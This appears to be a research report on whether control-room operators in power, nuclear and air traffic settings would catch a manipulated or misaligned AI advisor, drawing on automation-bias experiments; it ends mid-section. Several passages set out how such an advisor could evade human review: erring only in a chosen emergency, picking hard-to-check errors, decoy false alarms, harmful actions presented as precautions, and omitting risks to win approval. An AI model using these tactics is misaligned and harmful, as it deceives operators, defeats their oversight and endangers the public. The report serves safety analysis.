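# When control-room operators follow a manipulated AI advisor

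## Control rooms, AI advisors and the ways advice can go wrong

A control room is the place from which a small team watches and steers a power grid, a nuclear or chemical plant, or a region of airspace. The people on duty there are operators. Some of them now work with an AI advisor, a system that recommends a diagnosis or an action and leaves the decision to the operator. The usual safeguard against bad advice is human-in-the-loop review: a person must approve a recommendation before it takes effect. (The European Union's AI Act also provides for human oversight of high-risk systems.)

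The safeguard works only if the person notices that the advice is bad. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how often people notice, mostly by giving them wrong advice that simulates an accidental failure. A manipulated advisor's advice is instead bad on purpose, either because an outsider has tampered with it or because the model itself pursues aims that its users do not share. Researchers do not appear to have tested licensed operators with a deliberately misleading AI advisor, so the evidence has to come from related studies.

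### What a crew does in an upset

An upset is any departure from normal operation that requires a response, such as a stopped pump, a failed line or rising pressure. The first response is usually automatic. A nuclear plant's protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Relays on a grid disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, and shutdown systems in a chemical plant close valves when pressure or temperature passes a set limit. These systems generally act on sensor readings without waiting for approval, so an AI advisor that only talks to the operator has no direct way to stop them. But they cover only the conditions their designers foresaw, and people must still bring the plant to a safe state afterwards.

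The crew first sees the upset as a burst of alarms. One fault can set off dozens, because equipment downstream of the failed part also starts to malfunction, and the operators have to work out which alarm points to the cause. A nuclear crew then turns to written emergency procedures, which are made up of branching steps (if this pressure is below that value, go to another procedure). Typically the supervisor reads out a step, an operator at the panel checks the instrument and reports back, and the supervisor decides where to go next. This gives several people a chance to catch a wrong reading, although they may well all miss it if they are looking at the same screen.

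Grid operators follow scripts less closely. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), they are highly trained engineers who mostly explore solutions by hand and then validate a decision in a simulation tool. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that the main limit on capacity in air traffic management is how much traffic the controllers can monitor.

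The time operators have to respond varies widely. Nuclear safety analyses commonly assume that the crew does nothing useful for the first ten to thirty minutes. North American grid rules allow at most thirty minutes to bring power flows back under the limits that guard against cascading outages. An air traffic controller with two converging aircraft may have a minute or two. Any verification, meaning a comparison of the advice with other information before acting on it, has to fit into that time. Verification is most useful when the other information is independent, meaning that it does not pass through the AI advisor or the systems that feed it. Operators can get independent information from a field worker who reads a local gauge, but not from a second screen that draws on the same database as the advisor.

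### What the tools of late 2026 are allowed to do

US nuclear plants use language models mainly for paperwork, although headlines suggest that AI has already moved into the control room. In October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to integrate AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. According to the same article, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length, the models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Nuclearn, a startup with more than 65 US partners, sells software that searches a plant's records so that staff can file government documents faster or find out how somebody solved a problem before.

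The other product in the article is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon developed with three industry bodies and launched in August 2026. It is mainly a document search tool. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants, one that answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides and technical reports, and one that finds relevant past events at nuclear plants. Early adopters, including Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, piloted them for six months. According to NEI Magazine, each answer includes citations that staff can check. These citations are a good defence against invented text but help much less against omission, because staff get no link to a record that NIVA leaves out.

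NIVA retrieves information, so strictly speaking it is not an AI advisor. The separation between retrieval and advice may not last long. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and aimed to start a pilot before the end of 2026. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have gone further with PRO-AID, a system at a test facility for reactor components. It compares live readings with a simulation of normal behaviour, assigns probabilities to possible faults and uses a language model to explain the result, as Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or the long term, because of regulation and risk, according to a Chinese summary of the *Spectrum* article, 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). Even if he is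 right, an AI's diagnosis can still determine what the operator decides.

Software for grid alarms is drifting the same way. aLLarMa, an application from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), lets operators ask plain-English questions about alarm and network data. Slides by EPRI (2026) list "Basic Suggested Actions" among its latest updates, so it is partly a recommendation tool. EPRI also claims in the slides that the design eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, make a more modest claim. They say that the language model can only fill in query templates that people have validated beforehand, and that one type of hallucination becomes extremely rare. The templates restrain the model, but they would not protect against someone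 altering the alarm database.

A few grid control rooms now have tools that recommend actions, mostly to deal with congestion, when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. One cheap remedy is to change the grid's topology by opening and closing switches to reroute the power. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, proposes such remedies up to 24 hours ahead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It shows a range of options with evidence for and against each, and the human operator makes and carries out every decision. Eight senior operators were using it when Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, but the evaluation did not test poor advice.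 De Oliveira and colleagues report that a system of neural networks and random forests recommends voltage settings in Japan's Nagano region, and that it has reduced switching operations while keeping voltages within their target ranges.

NESO, Britain's grid operator, interviewed vendors and other grid companies for its survey *Network Topology Optimisation* and found topology tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission system operators. Only a handful of companies had begun to add machine learning, so most of the tools are not AI in the narrow sense. Usually a support team runs the calculation and then advises the operators, and the tools are not integrated with the systems that monitor and control the grid. NESO concludes that the tools are still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

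AINETUS is an open-source attempt to take such tools further. It grew out of AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. Its agents learn by trial and error on a simulated grid, then recommend topology changes or redispatch (orders to some generators to produce more and to others to produce less). Other components estimate how uncertain a recommendation is and try to explain it. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists the project at the "Sandbox" stage, the foundation's earliest, with voltage control and alarm management as future uses. In the February 2026 slides *AINETUS*, Bessa describes suggestions that operators can adopt and reports tests of the components within the research project, but these tests are still some way from use on a working shift.

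A successful AI advisor can end up acting without approval, as happened in Switzerland. Swissgrid, the national grid operator, built a tool to recommend which reserve power to call on when supply and demand are out of balance. The control-room team was sceptical and hardly used it, so the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the advisor into an autopilot that activates the reserves by itself, as Steiner recounts in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. Operators still check the results regularly, but they no longer approve each action.

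The congestion tools work hours ahead, when an operator has time to run a simulation or ask a colleague. Advice is hardest to review during an upset, when few of these tools yet operate. However, AINETUS currently focuses on real-time grid support, and alarm assistants are useful when there are too many alarms to read.

### Honest errors, compromised advisors and misaligned advisors

Suppose a congestion tool recommends splitting a substation in two, which would overload a line. The recommendation may be an unintended error. According to NESO's survey, machine-learning tools typically make such errors because they are fragile when the network changes and their accuracy is less dependable on data unlike their training data. A tool trained before a new line entered service might recommend what would have been right for the old grid.

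A compromised advisor gives the same recommendation because an outsider has tampered with its model, data or output. The attacker could corrupt the training data so that the model errs in one grid state, falsify the live measurements that feed it, or change the text on its way to the screen. NESO's list also includes vulnerability to perturbed data. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the AI4REALNET project tests its agents against simulated cyberattacks and failures, but testing how well an agent recovers doesn't show whether an operator would notice the problem.

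Official concern about attackers using AI tools grew in late 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner's (2026) article on the warning, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, describes breached systems and stolen data but does not mention tampering with AI advisors.

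An AI advisor can be misaligned without an intruder having tampered with it. Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and it can end up with aims they did not intend. For example, an advisor rewarded whenever operators accepted its recommendations might learn to give good advice, but it might also learn to leave out the risks that make operators hesitate. The line between misalignment and honest error is blurry, and it is more useful for operators to ask whether the bad advice adapts to the checks people make. A misaligned advisor may look exactly like a compromised one to an operator, but the remedies differ. Access controls and a clean reinstallation help against an intruder, but they do not fix a model whose authentic version is misaligned.

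Deliberate errors follow a different pattern from accidental ones, which makes an advisor's track record less useful. Say an operator has checked 300 recommendations and found all of them sound. If errors occur at random with a fixed probability *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the advisor errs less than 1% of the time. This reasoning fails if the advisor gives sound advice in every ordinary situation and bad advice in a single chosen one, because the operator learns nothing about the exception from 300 ordinary cases.

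Intended errors can also be plausible. Some honest errors are easy to spot because they are absurd, such as a proposal to switch a line that is already out of service. A manipulated advisor can choose a harmful recommendation that passes operators' usual checks and supply a good explanation for it. It can also wait for a moment when the action would do more harm. The same bad switching action might do little harm on a quiet Sunday but a great deal in a storm, with one line down for repair and the crew busy on the phone.

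An outside attacker has to know the plant well to choose the right moment, and automatic protection may contain the damage. The actions that could do the most harm are often the ones crews check most carefully. An investigation afterwards may also expose the tampering, so an attacker may get only one good chance. A misaligned advisor faces fewer of these obstacles, since its ordinary work already gives it a view of the plant's state.

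### How operators come to rely on automation

Concern about how people supervise automation is much older than language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. The operator gets less practice and gradually loses the skills needed to step in. Bainbridge also saw that if a computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator judging this way can miss a deliberate error that was designed to look acceptable.

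One of the failures that later researchers named is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. Suppose, for example, that an AI advisor in a chemical plant attributes a tank's rising level reading to a faulty sensor. An operator with automation bias sides with the advisor even though a second gauge and a worker at the tank both confirm that the level is rising.

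Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. A grid operator who simulates every recommended switching action in the first month, but only one in ten after half a year of good results, may be complacent, depending on which failures are possible. Checking one in ten could be sensible if the advisor makes only accidental errors that are rare and harmless, but it is far too little if the advisor has been manipulated.

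Both habits lead to two kinds of error. One is the commission error, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by splitting the substation as recommended and overloading the line. Experimenters often report the follow rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators carry out.

An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no warning. The best-known control-room case, which did not involve AI, began on 14 August 2003, when the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without alerting anyone. For more than an hour, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, even as lines failed and people outside the control room phoned to report problems. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people. A manipulated advisor could cause the same kind of error by giving no warning, and requiring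 a person to approve each recommendation would not prevent it, because there would be no recommendation to review.

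## Laboratory experiments in which the advice is wrong

Most of what psychologists know about people following bad advice comes from variations on one experiment. A participant runs a simulated plant or aircraft with the help of an automated aid, which gives correct advice many times in a row. Then the aid gives a wrong recommendation, while the gauges that contradict it still work. The researchers measure how often participants follow the wrong recommendation. The better versions include a control group that faces the same problem without an aid, because some people would get it wrong anyway.

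The run of good advice gives participants a reason to rely on the aid, and the working gauges let a careful person catch the error. If nothing contradicted the aid, following it would be sensible. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat contradicting evidence as part of the concept, so a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if visible instrument readings contradict it, but not if there are no such readings.

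These aids are much simpler than an AI advisor. Most display a scripted message, and the researchers decide beforehand when it will be wrong.

### Wrong advice in the cockpit

The best-known result comes from a flight simulation. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one when pilots had to shut down the more badly damaged of two engines. According to Skitka's *Automation*, the automated monitoring pointed to one engine and the traditional gauges to the other. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty recommendation, and 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake. These percentages are second-hand, and without the group sizes it is hard to tell how reliable the difference is. At face value, the automated checklist raised the error rate by about 50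 percentage points, though some pilots would have made the error without it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another set of trials, in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they had heard during their preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available. Caution may explain part of this, since shutting down a healthy engine is usually a smaller mistake than ignoring a real fire.

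In Skitka's simpler task, students tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported waypoints and watched gauges while an aid announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, so the only rational response to a disagreement was to trust the gauges. On average they still followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 in a group without the aid.

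The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. When Skitka asked them afterwards, they guessed that about 82% of its directives had been correct, but the true figure was 94%. The aid also improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at average performance would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having.

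Control rooms have crews, so it matters whether a second person catches the error. Skitka tested this with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong directives, and pairs did no better than individuals. The "co-pilots" had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the display. The second person in a control room also has other work to do during an upset.

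### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated plant

Process-control microworlds, which are simplified computer simulations of a plant, come closer to an operator's job. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) used one in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. After several trials of correct advice, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. The group without advice took longer and made slightly less accurate diagnoses. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

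One likely reason is that people notice when the advice they expect does not appear, and go back to the gauges. That would not apply to an alarm system that is also silent when the plant is healthy, as in the FirstEnergy control room in 2003. So the result does not mean that a manipulated advisor does less harm by giving no advice.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) has the most informative data, because the software logged what each participant looked at. The experiments used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. Valves leak or stick, sensors fail, and the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair. Tank levels, flows and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to confirm.

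The first experiment had 56 engineering students, who trained on the system and passed a test before they started. Fourteen of them worked without an aid. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the experimenters warned them that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then got 18 faults right. It got the 19th wrong, and 18 of the 42 students ordered the wrong repair, a follow rate of 43%. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. (Some versions of the aid also recommended or carried out the repair, but the follow rate did not differ significantly between them.)

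On the earlier faults, students with the aid diagnosed about 100% correctly, compared with 91% for students working alone. The students who ended up with the wrong repair were competent, and the aid had been improving their diagnoses.

A second experiment, with 88 other students, tested how experience with the aid changes the result. For half of them, the aid failed once at the start. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

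| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Aid had never failed before | Aid had failed once at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single early failure cut the follow rate from 20% to just under 5%. Training could use this finding by deliberately exposing trainees to failures. The length of the good record had no significant effect, and the difference was in the opposite direction from what Manzey and colleagues expected. A long good record may still be harmful, because twenty correct diagnoses took only about two hours, and operators may work with the same system for years.

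The follow rate also varies widely between experiments that look alike. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which students used a similar aid for the same kind of task. In one, 21% of students committed the error, and in the other, 75%.

### False alarms and missed dangers in prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software flagged the dangerous drug. In others it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one, and in the rest it gave no alerts. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and they had read that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

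Without alerts, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49% of the scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%. When the software missed the danger, students did considerably worse than with no alerts, prescribing the drug in 78% of the scenarios. False alarms led students to leave out the safe drug in 64% of the scenarios, compared with 7% when there were no alerts.

As with the engine fire, caution may explain some of this, because leaving out a drug feels safer than giving a harmful one. A manipulated advisor could exploit the same caution in operators by presenting a harmful action as a precaution. For example, it could recommend that a grid operator take a healthy line out of service because the line might soon fail.

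Lyell and colleagues also always put the missed danger and the false alarm in the same scenario, though they did not set out to study the effect of pairing them. A student who had just dealt with the false alarm may have thought the patient's problem was solved and checked the other drugs less carefully. The experiment cannot separate this decoy effect from ordinary reliance on the software, but somebody tampering with an alarm system could try using a false alarm to draw attention away from a real danger.

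### Why people follow advice that the gauges contradict

The simplest explanation is that people rely on the aid's message instead of checking the gauges, so they never see the evidence against it. Another possibility is that they look, notice the conflict and follow the aid because they give its advice more weight. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and compare it to negligence. They call the second strong automation bias, in which the operator defers to the system as if it had higher authority. A third, stranger possibility is that people look at the contrary reading without taking it in.

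These explanations call for different remedies. If operators don't check, a rule that makes them open the relevant screens should help. It would do little for operators who see the conflict and defer to the machine, or for those who look at the screens without taking in what they show.

To test whether people give more weight to the machine, Skitka removed the need to search for information. Seventy students read a description of a damaged aircraft in which the computer blamed one engine and the gauges blamed the other. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for both sources. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. A version about an overheating car, with 69 other students, gave an average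 of −0.01.

Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to check. The scenarios make a general deference to computers unlikely, although some individuals consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. But the students read both facts on paper, with percentages, so they had no opportunity to overlook a conflict as an operator might on a busy display.

Failing to check only partly explains why students followed wrong advice in the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues. In total, 29 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. According to the logs, 13 of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 16 had opened every one, and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid.

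The time that students spent on each reading in the first experiment offers a clue to what happened to those 16. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than they had on ordinary faults, when everything did fit. They may not have noticed the contradiction, since a person who noticed it and decided to overrule it would presumably hesitate at least briefly.

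In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the students who accepted the diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Only one could report the contradiction, and that student gave no clear reason for ignoring it. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall how two of the readings related to each other. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar gaps in memory.

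The students' recall is imperfect evidence of what they noticed. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes simulated flights with false fire warnings in which pilots justified shutting down the engine by recalling several other signs of fire, none of which had been present. People can evidently invent supporting evidence after a decision, so the students might have registered the low nitrogen flow and then misremembered it. The reading times make this less likely, but they come from a different group of students, and the recall data come from only five people. Looking without seeing is the best explanation for these errors, but it has not been proven.

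### The attention account

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to bring these findings together in a 2010 review. They start from the fact that attention is limited and people move it to where it seems needed. When an aid is nearly always right, checking it nearly always turns out to be unnecessary, so the operator checks a little less and uses the time for something else. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes it easier to skip the next check. A failure of the aid makes the operator check more, and this effect is much stronger.

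On this account, complacency and most automation bias have the same origin. An operator can withdraw attention by not opening a screen, or by opening it out of habit while thinking about something else. Personality, workload and the properties of the aid affect how much attention the operator withdraws.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, although they kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. They checked less when checking took more work, completing 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. In the second experiment, students who had seen the aid fail at the start trusted it less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking never relaxed in the same way, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings over the whole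 session, compared with 92% for the others. An operator's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a larger randomised experiment with similar results. In it, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

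Other results fit less well. If divided attention is the cause, interruptions and complicated cases should increase errors, but Lyell and colleagues found no significant effect of either. The students in Skitka's experiment also kept following wrong directives even though the aid was wrong repeatedly. The likely difference from the capsule simulation is feedback. In the simulation, a wrong repair leaves the warning light red, so participants find out that the aid misled them, whereas a student who presses the wrong button during a busy tracking task may never realise it. If that is right, a failure protects people against later wrong advice only when they learn about it.

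### Experts, cadets and the rejection of good advice

Nearly all the participants described so far were students with a few hours of practice. Some evidence suggests that experts working on familiar tasks are harder to mislead. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Manzey and colleagues cite research on pilots in which experts paid more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and greater attention was associated with more accurate decisions.

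But experience doesn't always help. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Mosier suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. Feeling accountable may matter more than experience. In the 1998 study, pilots who felt more accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so it does not show that holding people accountable would make them check.

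The most recent comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

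Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For the trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both are still low compared with the other experiments. One reason may be that participants here committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas in the capsule simulation the diagnosis arrived with the alarm.

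Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but there are other possible explanations. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In any case, the cadets were not experts at this task, which everybody had just learned.

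Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often cadets changed their answers. But they switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way, which is sensible if what they read is true.

People also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues point to evidence that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoid it afterwards, even when it performs better than they do. Rejecting good advice can be as serious as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

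It is unclear how often people reject good advice in this way. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. These percentages may be too high, because the count of trials appears to include those in which a person's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. Someone who keeps a right answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected any advice. The researchers count 1,592 trials, close to the total of about 1,560 expected if every easy trial with AI advice were included (702 people, five easy trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct warnings in only 8% of scenarios.

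Aversion is a limited defence against a manipulated advisor because it leads operators to discount good advice as well as bad. An attacker could even exploit it by having the advisor make a few obvious mistakes in quiet periods, which might teach operators to ignore warnings they will later need.

### What carries over to intended errors

Researchers in these experiments act a little like attackers. They let the aid build up a good record and then insert a wrong message when they choose. Participants cannot see the reason for the error, so a first failure after 18 correct diagnoses would look the same to them if an attacker had planted it. The rate at which participants follow the aid's first wrong diagnosis is therefore reasonable evidence of how often people would follow a compromised advisor that works normally until the attack.

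These experiments also suggest that an honest but fallible advisor may be safer in one respect, because operators who find out about its occasional mistakes keep checking its advice. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one such mistake reduced the follow rate by about three quarters. If a manipulated advisor makes no visible mistakes before the attack, operators don't have this reason to check it.

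In other ways the experiments are too easy. The researchers chose errors that a few readings would expose, and they left those readings intact. An attacker might falsify the readings, and would look for errors that take a lot of work to check, where students skipped the most steps. The aids in these studies also could not answer a sceptical question or change their explanation when somebody checked. A manipulated advisor could do both, and it would gain credibility from any genuine tests that the authentic version had passed.

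However, the participants were mostly students who had known the system for a day or two and had nothing at stake. A licensed operator knows the plant, has colleagues and would face the consequences of a mistake. It is unknown whether these advantages outweigh the attacker's, so neither 43% nor any other figure here can be taken as the chance that an operator would follow a manipulated advisor.

The experiments are more useful as a warning that looking at the right readings is not always enough to verify the advice. Most of these participants knew that the aid could be wrong, many had instructions to check it, and they could see the contrary evidence with a click or a glance. In the first capsule experiment, 11 of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed. After such an error in a real control room, an investigator reading the logs would find that the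 operator had followed the checking procedure in full.

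## Experiments on time pressure

Operators have little time to check advice during a process upset. The experiments only partly support the expectation that people with less time will check less and so follow wrong advice more often. Some found no such effect.

### When a check is worth the delay

A check has a cost even when the advice is good, because the fault continues while the operator looks at other readings. An operator could in principle compare that cost with what the check is likely to save. Checking pays if

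*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss the operator then avoids, and *c* the cost of the delay.

Suppose a check reveals 80% of errors, acting on a wrong recommendation costs €500,000, and the delay from checking costs €2,000. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × €500,000 = €4,000, so it is worthwhile. If only one in 500 is wrong, it saves €800, and the operator does better to skip it. Even at one in 100, a check is no longer worthwhile if the delay costs €5,000, as it might while a line is overheating. Operators don't do this calculation during an upset, but it shows that skipping a check isn't always careless.

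The operator has to estimate *p* from experience, and a good record lowers the estimate. If the operator starts with no idea of the error rate, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next recommendation is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* sound ones in a row. With a delay cost of 2, checking is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls below 0.005, which takes 199 sound recommendations. With a delay cost of 5, the threshold is 0.0125 and 79 are enough, so a shorter record seems to justify skipping the check when the situation is more urgent.

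The estimate is an average, so it doesn't apply when an adversary chooses the occasion. Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 recommendations a year, ten of them in severe emergencies, and an attacker corrupts one of those ten. Averaged over the year, *p* is 0.001 and a check saves 0.4, which is too little to justify a delay even when delay does little harm. In an emergency, however, *p* is 0.1 and a check saves 40, eight times the loss of 5 from a delay.

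An attacker can also lower *d* by picking an error that the usual check would reveal only one time in ten. The expected saving then drops from 40 to 5, which just offsets the loss from the delay. The danger is as great as before, but the operator needs a different check, such as a call to a field worker.

Haste probably lowers *d* as well, because people notice less when they hurry. So time pressure could lead operators to follow wrong advice by making them skip the check or do it badly. But it can also make relying on advice more sensible, since hurrying worsens a person's judgement but usually not a computer's. More reliance under time pressure therefore doesn't by itself show that operators make more mistakes.

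### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The best evidence on working professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye, and some genetic tests are unreliable if the percentage is too low. Nearly all participants were pathologists, and just over half had more than 15 years of experience.

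Participants judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images again with a real AI model's predictions on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the others.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) had changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction, and 29 had changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. The changes from right to wrong were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each.

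The 7% is not a follow rate, because the 560 estimates include those where the model was right and those where the pathologist had been wrong from the start. The share of pathologists who gave up a correct answer when the model contradicted it must be higher. But some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without the model. The equal counts are also weak evidence that time pressure has no effect. With so few cases, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points, which is a large difference relative to a rate of 7%.

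The countdown did make the pathologists move further towards the AI's figure. Someone who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, which scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

Errors in the 38 harmful cases also seemed to be larger under time pressure. The final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, although not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the errors varied so much that a gap of this size between two sets of 19 cases could easily be chance.

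A second analysis of the same data, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), uses a regression to separate the AI's influence from that of the pathologist's earlier estimate. Without the countdown, the earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's prediction 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The AI had less influence, but still some, when its prediction was further from the truth than the pathologist's earlier estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. This paper cannot count as a replication because it uses the same answers from the same 28 people.

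The pathologists felt about as confident when they hurried. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related paper that also covers 560 estimates, reports that their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If operators are similar, they can't count on feeling doubtful when haste has made them rely on the AI.

Relying on the AI was sensible on the whole. Working alone, the pathologists were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The AI was imperfect but had not been manipulated, and it offset some of the error that time pressure added. Someone who manipulated a model would benefit from the same reliance.

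### Puzzles with a timer

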